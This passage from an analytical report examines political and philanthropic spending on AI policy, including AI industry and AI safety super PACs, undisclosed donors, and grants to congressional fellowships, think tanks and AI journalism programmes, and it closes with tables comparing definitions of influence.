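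The industry's reserve was less threatening by the autumn. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The super PACs' largest bet in November was on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of the Republicans they backed also lost. PaidForPolitics nevertheless found that 69 percent of the network's money in decided general-election races had backed the winner, which is easier in safe seats.

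Other totals skew the comparison by counting Anthropic's money as the industry's. Campaign Legal Center says AI companies, executives and investors have given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups. That is more than twice what Leading the Future's super PACs received, and it includes money Anthropic gave to Leading the Future's main opponent. The total can be a fair measure of how much AI wealth is entering politics, but it is wrong to use it for the money against regulation.

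The low totals that safety advocates have used are also wrong. *The Influence Machine* put election spending by the safety side's committees at about $5.5 million. The real figure was five times that by late June and eight times that by November. Supporters of AI safety can no longer say that their side is barely present in election campaigns.

### Donors nobody can name

Most of Public First Action's money comes from donors whose names aren't public. Anthropic was its only disclosed donor in April. If the $80 million included just $20 million from Anthropic, as much as $60 million came from others. A few of them may also have given directly to the super PACs, which have to name their donors. The super PACs' named donors include Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic.

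Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated a minimum for the hidden election money in the spring. By then, Public First Action had given at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic's condition on its gift meant the gift couldn't legally have funded those transfers, so the money must have come from donors who remain anonymous.

The $5.5 million figure for the spring transfers is out of date. The super PACs had spent $26.8 million by November, over $21 million more. Unless named donors supplied nearly all of the difference, the anonymous share has grown a lot. Anonymous donors could have paid for most of the network's campaign.

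Transformer found this ironic, since Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. It argued that voters should be able to learn who pays to persuade them, just as the group wants the public to be able to check AI models for dangers. It conceded that the two kinds of openness have different purposes, and said the arrangement is common in Washington. Transformer itself depends on AI safety money, which makes its criticism somewhat more credible.

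Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, citing a general policy. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was working to "elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards", which doesn't answer the complaint. Cohen said that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard". That is true, but it would equally excuse the industry's nonprofits.

In the spring, Transformer compared the group unfavourably with Leading the Future, whose super PACs named all their donors. But the industry side was not fully transparent either. Leading the Future helps fund Build American AI, which almost certainly has other, undisclosed donors. The AI search company Perplexity may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, but it gave $100,000 through a technically separate company.

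Leading the Future's advantage in transparency has looked smaller since October, when, Bot Mutiny reports, The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's questions. The sum is more than five times the $5.5 million that Transformer traced to Public First Action's hidden donors, but the two aren't equivalent because Leading the Future's main donors are known and those behind the $5.5 million are not.

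Innovation Council Action is harder to check than either network. Taylor Budowich, a longtime adviser to Trump, leads the group, which supports the administration's approach to AI regulation. It is a 501(c)(4) and does not disclose its donors. Transformer expected it to set up a super PAC, but PaidForPolitics lists only Leading the Future's committees on the industry side. The $36.0 million therefore excludes anything Innovation Council Action spent.

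The safety side's secrecy about its donors also prevents anyone from testing the critics' main claim, that a handful of effective-altruist billionaires pay for everything. Moskovitz, Anthropic's employees or people with no connection to either could have given most of the anonymous money. Public First Action's tax return for 2026 should eventually show how much it raised and spent, but not who gave.

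## Does money for research, training and journalism count as influence?

Registered lobbying and election spending make up a small part of AI safety funding. Most of the rest pays for research, training, policy papers and journalism. Critics say this spending shapes AI policy even though it isn't legally lobbying.

### The critics' argument and the replies

*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, gives the fullest version of the argument. Its writer, Alexander Muse, compares donors to a patron who never tells a painter what to paint but hires only painters whose work already suits his taste. Muse calls this "selection power". He argues that a donor who chooses which reporters, congressional fellows and think-tank experts to pay doesn't need to give orders, so investigators will never find any. He adds that the same few donors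 pay people in all three groups, so a senator who hears the same warning from a newspaper, a fellow and an expert witness might mistake it for three independent opinions.

Some people in the movement openly want to buy more influence. A post from The Counterfactual, republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges donors to put billions into mass media, advertising and political organising, with the donors named. But it also says that AI safety "hasn't really tried yet" to reach a mass audience. It estimates that the field's biggest media project, the documentary *The AI Doc*, sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States. In a Yale poll from spring 2026, voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. If donors had already spent a billion dollars on propaganda, it had had little visible effect by then.

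Technical research made up less than half of the 2025 AI safety commitments from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. Defenders often say that most grants pay for technical work, which is a slight exaggeration in its case. Technical research and field-building together made up a clear majority, but field-building includes training people, which is one of the things critics object to.

Defenders also point out that grantees disagree with their funders. Mike Levine, then a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that many of its AI policy grantees "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". That makes it unlikely that the grants simply buy agreement, though a funder can support some dissenters and still favour its own views overall.

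The critics' argument also applies to far more than AI safety. If choosing whom to pay counts as influence, so do university donations and company research grants. OpenAI and Microsoft funded a $10 million AI programme for local news organisations in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). OpenAI then promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). Google provided the first grant for a Northwestern University programme that supports investigative reporters. Data-Driven Reporting Project's *Thirteen more investigative projects to receive financial and technical support* states that Google had no part in choosing the projects. AI safety donors give much the same assurance.

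Other foundations are trying to change the focus of the debate. The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists, with the stated aim of "refocusing policymaking discourse on real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". A pooled fund called Humanity AI announced more than $18 million in grants for work on AI and democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education.

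Muse could accept all of these examples and say that OpenAI and Ford are buying influence too. That would be consistent, but the complaint would no longer be specific to AI safety. The argument would then be about how much each funder spends, what it wants, and whether the public can see who is paying.

### Horizon's fellows in Congress

The nearly $3 million that Open Philanthropy set aside in 2022 paid for the first group of Horizon fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees.

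A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts through a seemingly separate foundation.

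Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no particular policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. Both noted that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technology fellows in Congress.

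Open Philanthropy's own documents make these answers less reassuring. In an August 2022 document, it said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect any particular worldview. Its website said fellows would help draft legislation. Open Philanthropy may not have screened anyone, but it clearly expected the fellows to work on policy and hoped some of them would share its concerns.

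The list of placements also makes the fellows' influence on AI bills look larger than it was. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on matters related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip manufacturing and research. The committee later hired that fellow full-time, so it presumably found the work useful.

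Levine wouldn't tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant. According to Amuse on X, Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. If so, the two grants came to $14.7 million, more than the $4 million to $9 million that the six main safety groups spent on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025.

### Grants to RAND and Georgetown

The think-tank grants were much larger. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government for decades, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. Bordelon reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both of RAND's grants. Matheny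 had been CSET's founding director.

These grants total $112.5 million, but not all of it is AI safety money. RAND's larger grant was for biosecurity, which only partly overlaps with AI, and CSET studies technology and national security more broadly.

CSET fits the theory of selection power best, because Open Philanthropy provided nearly all its money and the centre might not exist without that funding. A spokesperson said CSET has complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers stress the harms AI already causes. Even if both statements are true, Open Philanthropy would still have decided that Washington should have a large new source of expert advice on AI.

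RAND researcher Jeff Alstott went beyond publishing research. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of a network of policy groups. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Bordelon that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it wasn't final, and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

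Many people would call that lobbying, whether or not Alstott met the legal test for a lobbyist. But it is weaker evidence about what the grant paid for, because RAND received the AI money in the same month as the email, and Alstott may well have started on the proposal before the money arrived.

The episode also doesn't show that the donors were serving Anthropic's interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition, but Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies most. The network was promoting licensing even though Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

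### What does $7,600 per story measure?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs fellowships, gives reporting grants and publishes Transformer. The Dossier attributes its $7,600 average to Tarbell's "own public accounting", but doesn't give the total or the number of stories. It says single grants go as high as $20,000. That is also the maximum for Tarbell's reporting grants, so the average almost certainly covers those grants and not the fellows' salaries.

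The missing numbers can only be estimated. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, puts Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. At an average of $7,600 each, that would pay for about 53 grants. Tarbell's 2025 fundraising page mentions more than 25 funded projects, so 53 by 2026 is plausible. But on the same page, Tarbell planned $350,000 in grants for 2025 alone and treated $400,000 as a yearly amount, so the four-year total may have been higher. If it was $1 million, the same average would mean about 130 grants.

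So $7,600 is a believable average grant, but it isn't a reporter's pay for an article. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) says the money can cover any reporting cost. Creative Writing News lists travel, data and labour, and says teams can apply together. Not all the funded work predicts doom. Tarbell's examples include an investigation of the weapons company Anduril's ambitions in Britain and a project on AI's energy use.

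The figure would be even less accurate for the fellowships. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $135,000, and fellows spend nine months in a newsroom. If a fellow published one story a week, each story would cost roughly $1,900 to $3,500 in salary.

Critics could make a better case with Tarbell's total funding. Manifund's grant database entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists $26.0 million from 11 funders since 2022, 89 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. Some of that money is probably for future years. If all of it counted as persuasion, adding the $12.3 million in media and messaging grants that Weiss-Blatt identified would bring the total to about $38 million, still less than 4 percent of the billion dollars in "propaganda money".

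### Can Tarbell's donors influence the coverage?

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, describes one firewall between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Editors at the host newsrooms supervise the fellows. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. It also claims to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

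These rules deal with control over stories, while Muse's complaint is about who gets the money. An outside panel scores applications for reporting grants, but The Dossier points out that Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. The critics can also cite Tarbell's fundraising page, which lists journalists' scepticism about the dangers of advanced AI among the reasons newsrooms neglect the subject, and says AI deserves at least as much urgency as climate change. Tarbell plainly wants to change how the press covers AI, but that doesn't show that the stories it pays for are wrong or slanted.

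Muse applied for a grant and said a rejection would show that Tarbell was buying a viewpoint. But a selective programme rejects people of every opinion, so one rejection would prove very little. Neither Muse nor The Dossier tried the more useful test of comparing Tarbell-funded stories with other AI coverage from the same newsrooms.

A dispute at NBC News in late 2025 showed a practical weakness in the system. A Tarbell fellow there reported that OpenAI had threatened legal action against nonprofits that criticised it. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, found that OpenAI had complained privately about who paid the reporter, but not about the reporting. NBC then added a disclosure.

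OpenAI had a fair point, because readers should have known about the connection from the start. But the institute's $150,000 is less than 1 percent of the money on Manifund's list, so Coefficient Giving's influence matters most. Its spokesperson told Tani that it is not involved in coverage decisions.

Tani, the media editor at Semafor, found that Tarbell fellows had produced real scoops, including some stories that were positive about AI and some that criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

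### The $10 million journalism plan

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give $10 million to newsrooms and other AI reporting projects by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). A year earlier it had planned only a $500,000 trial of such grants. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though Abu-Fadel says some could be several million dollars.

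The first two grants total $730,000. *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton in partnership with NPR, gets $480,000. NPR's team covering power and influence gets $250,000. Newton had previously worked with Tarbell through the newsletter Platformer, and Roose told Semafor that it hadn't interfered with editorial decisions.

The other $9.3 million or so is still only a pledge. Grant applications are open until 11 December 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The priorities include lobbying and campaign finance, AI companies' conduct, Chinese AI, jobs, and AI's "transformative potential".

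A Tarbell grant to investigate Coefficient Giving or Public First Action would be good evidence of independence. Tarbell has already let its own publication, Transformer, criticise Public First Action for hiding its donors.

### Is AI safety money behind the opposition to data centres?

The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure* repeats a claim by the American Energy Institute that more than $39 million from foreign billionaires went to groups opposing data centres. The named donors are the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the hedge fund manager Chris Hohn. The main recipients are Indivisible, 350.org, Oil Change International, GAIA and the Sierra Club. None is an AI safety group, and neither donor is a large funder of AI safety work.

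The article doesn't explain what the grants were for. It lists $6.4 million for GAIA, $2.1 million for the Sierra Club, and $7.5 million for 350.org and Indivisible. The total is $16.0 million if those last two shared the $7.5 million, or $23.5 million if each received that amount, and the article doesn't make clear which is right. The recipients also campaign on many other subjects, such as fossil fuels and waste, so their total income from a donor is a poor measure of spending against data centres.

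Some of these groups do fight data centres. The Daily Wire reports that local Sierra Club chapters coach residents to oppose zoning changes and file lawsuits. According to Muse, Food and Water Watch organised the letter in which more than 230 groups asked Congress to halt new data centres, but the Daily Wire doesn't name that group among the top recipients.

Muse admits that the evidence about data centres is weaker than the evidence about effective-altruist funding. One example is a $1,255,000 gift from the Wyss Foundation to a financial reform group that later signed the letter, but the order of events doesn't show that the gift paid for the signature. Muse also cites a count in which 55 percent of the officials publicly opposing data centres were Republicans, who are unlikely to be following left-wing donors.

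The two movements could become closer. The Counterfactual calls on AI safety donors to help environmentalists and other groups that are angry about AI, and Tomorrow Together already backs candidates who want to regulate both AI and data centres. For now, the $39 million doesn't belong in any total for AI safety.

### Three definitions of influence

Much of the argument comes from people using "influence" to mean different things. Each of these definitions includes the one before it:

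1. **Registered lobbying** is what organisations report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act.
2. **Policy advocacy** also includes other work aimed at government decisions, such as policy papers, private briefings, fellows in public offices, issue advertising and election spending.
3. **Opinion and expertise** also includes technical research, training, education and journalism.

The table gives the narrowest definition that fits each case.

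| Case | Amount | Narrowest definition | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | $2.9m, and perhaps $11.8m more | Policy advocacy | Horizon denies having policy goals |
| RAND's AI grant | $5.5m | Policy advocacy | Some of the research may not concern policy |
| CSET | $97m | Policy advocacy | Covers more than AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025 | $157m | Opinion and expertise | Some results may inform AI rules |
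| Tarbell's funding since 2022 | $26.0m | Opinion and expertise | May include money for the $10m plan |
| Tarbell's newsroom plan | $10m | Opinion and expertise | Mostly still a pledge |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's local news programme | $20m | Opinion and expertise | Includes product credits |
| Groups opposing data centres | $39m | Policy advocacy in part | Not AI safety money, purpose unknown |

The total depends greatly on what counts as influence. In 2025, the main safety groups probably spent $2 million to $4.5 million on registered lobbying. Coefficient Giving's policy grants were perhaps $65 million to $100 million, and all its AI safety commitments came to $351 million or somewhat more.

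| Headline | Definition it needs |
|---|---|
| A billion dollars of AI safety lobbying | Registered lobbying, but the six main groups' total for 2024 and 2025 was roughly 110 to 240 times smaller |
| Weiss-Blatt's $500 million, $1 billion and $3 billion | Opinion and expertise |
| Sacks's billion of "propaganda money" | Only the part of opinion and expertise that pays for persuasion |
| The Dossier's $7,600 per story | Opinion and expertise |
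| Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion | Broader than all three, since it includes bed nets and animal welfare |
| Bull Moose Project's $43 billion | None, since most of the money is only pledged |
| Technology companies' $105 million | Registered lobbying, but on every subject |

A fair comparison uses the same definition for both sides and includes all the main groups. The Counterfactual compares the industry's $105 million with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2025. Both figures are for lobbying, but the first covers 11 large companies and the second covers one nonprofit. Americans for Responsible Innovation alone spent far more than $310,000. Still, the $310,000 figure suggests that the safety groups' combined lobbying was near the low end of the $4 million to $9 million range.

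Critics who use the broadest definition of influence count AI safety's research and training grants, but they usually compare them with the industry's lobbying or super PAC spending. A comparable industry total would also have to include policy staff, university grants, newsroom programmes, publicity and published research. Companies don't report most of that spending separately, so no reliable total exists.
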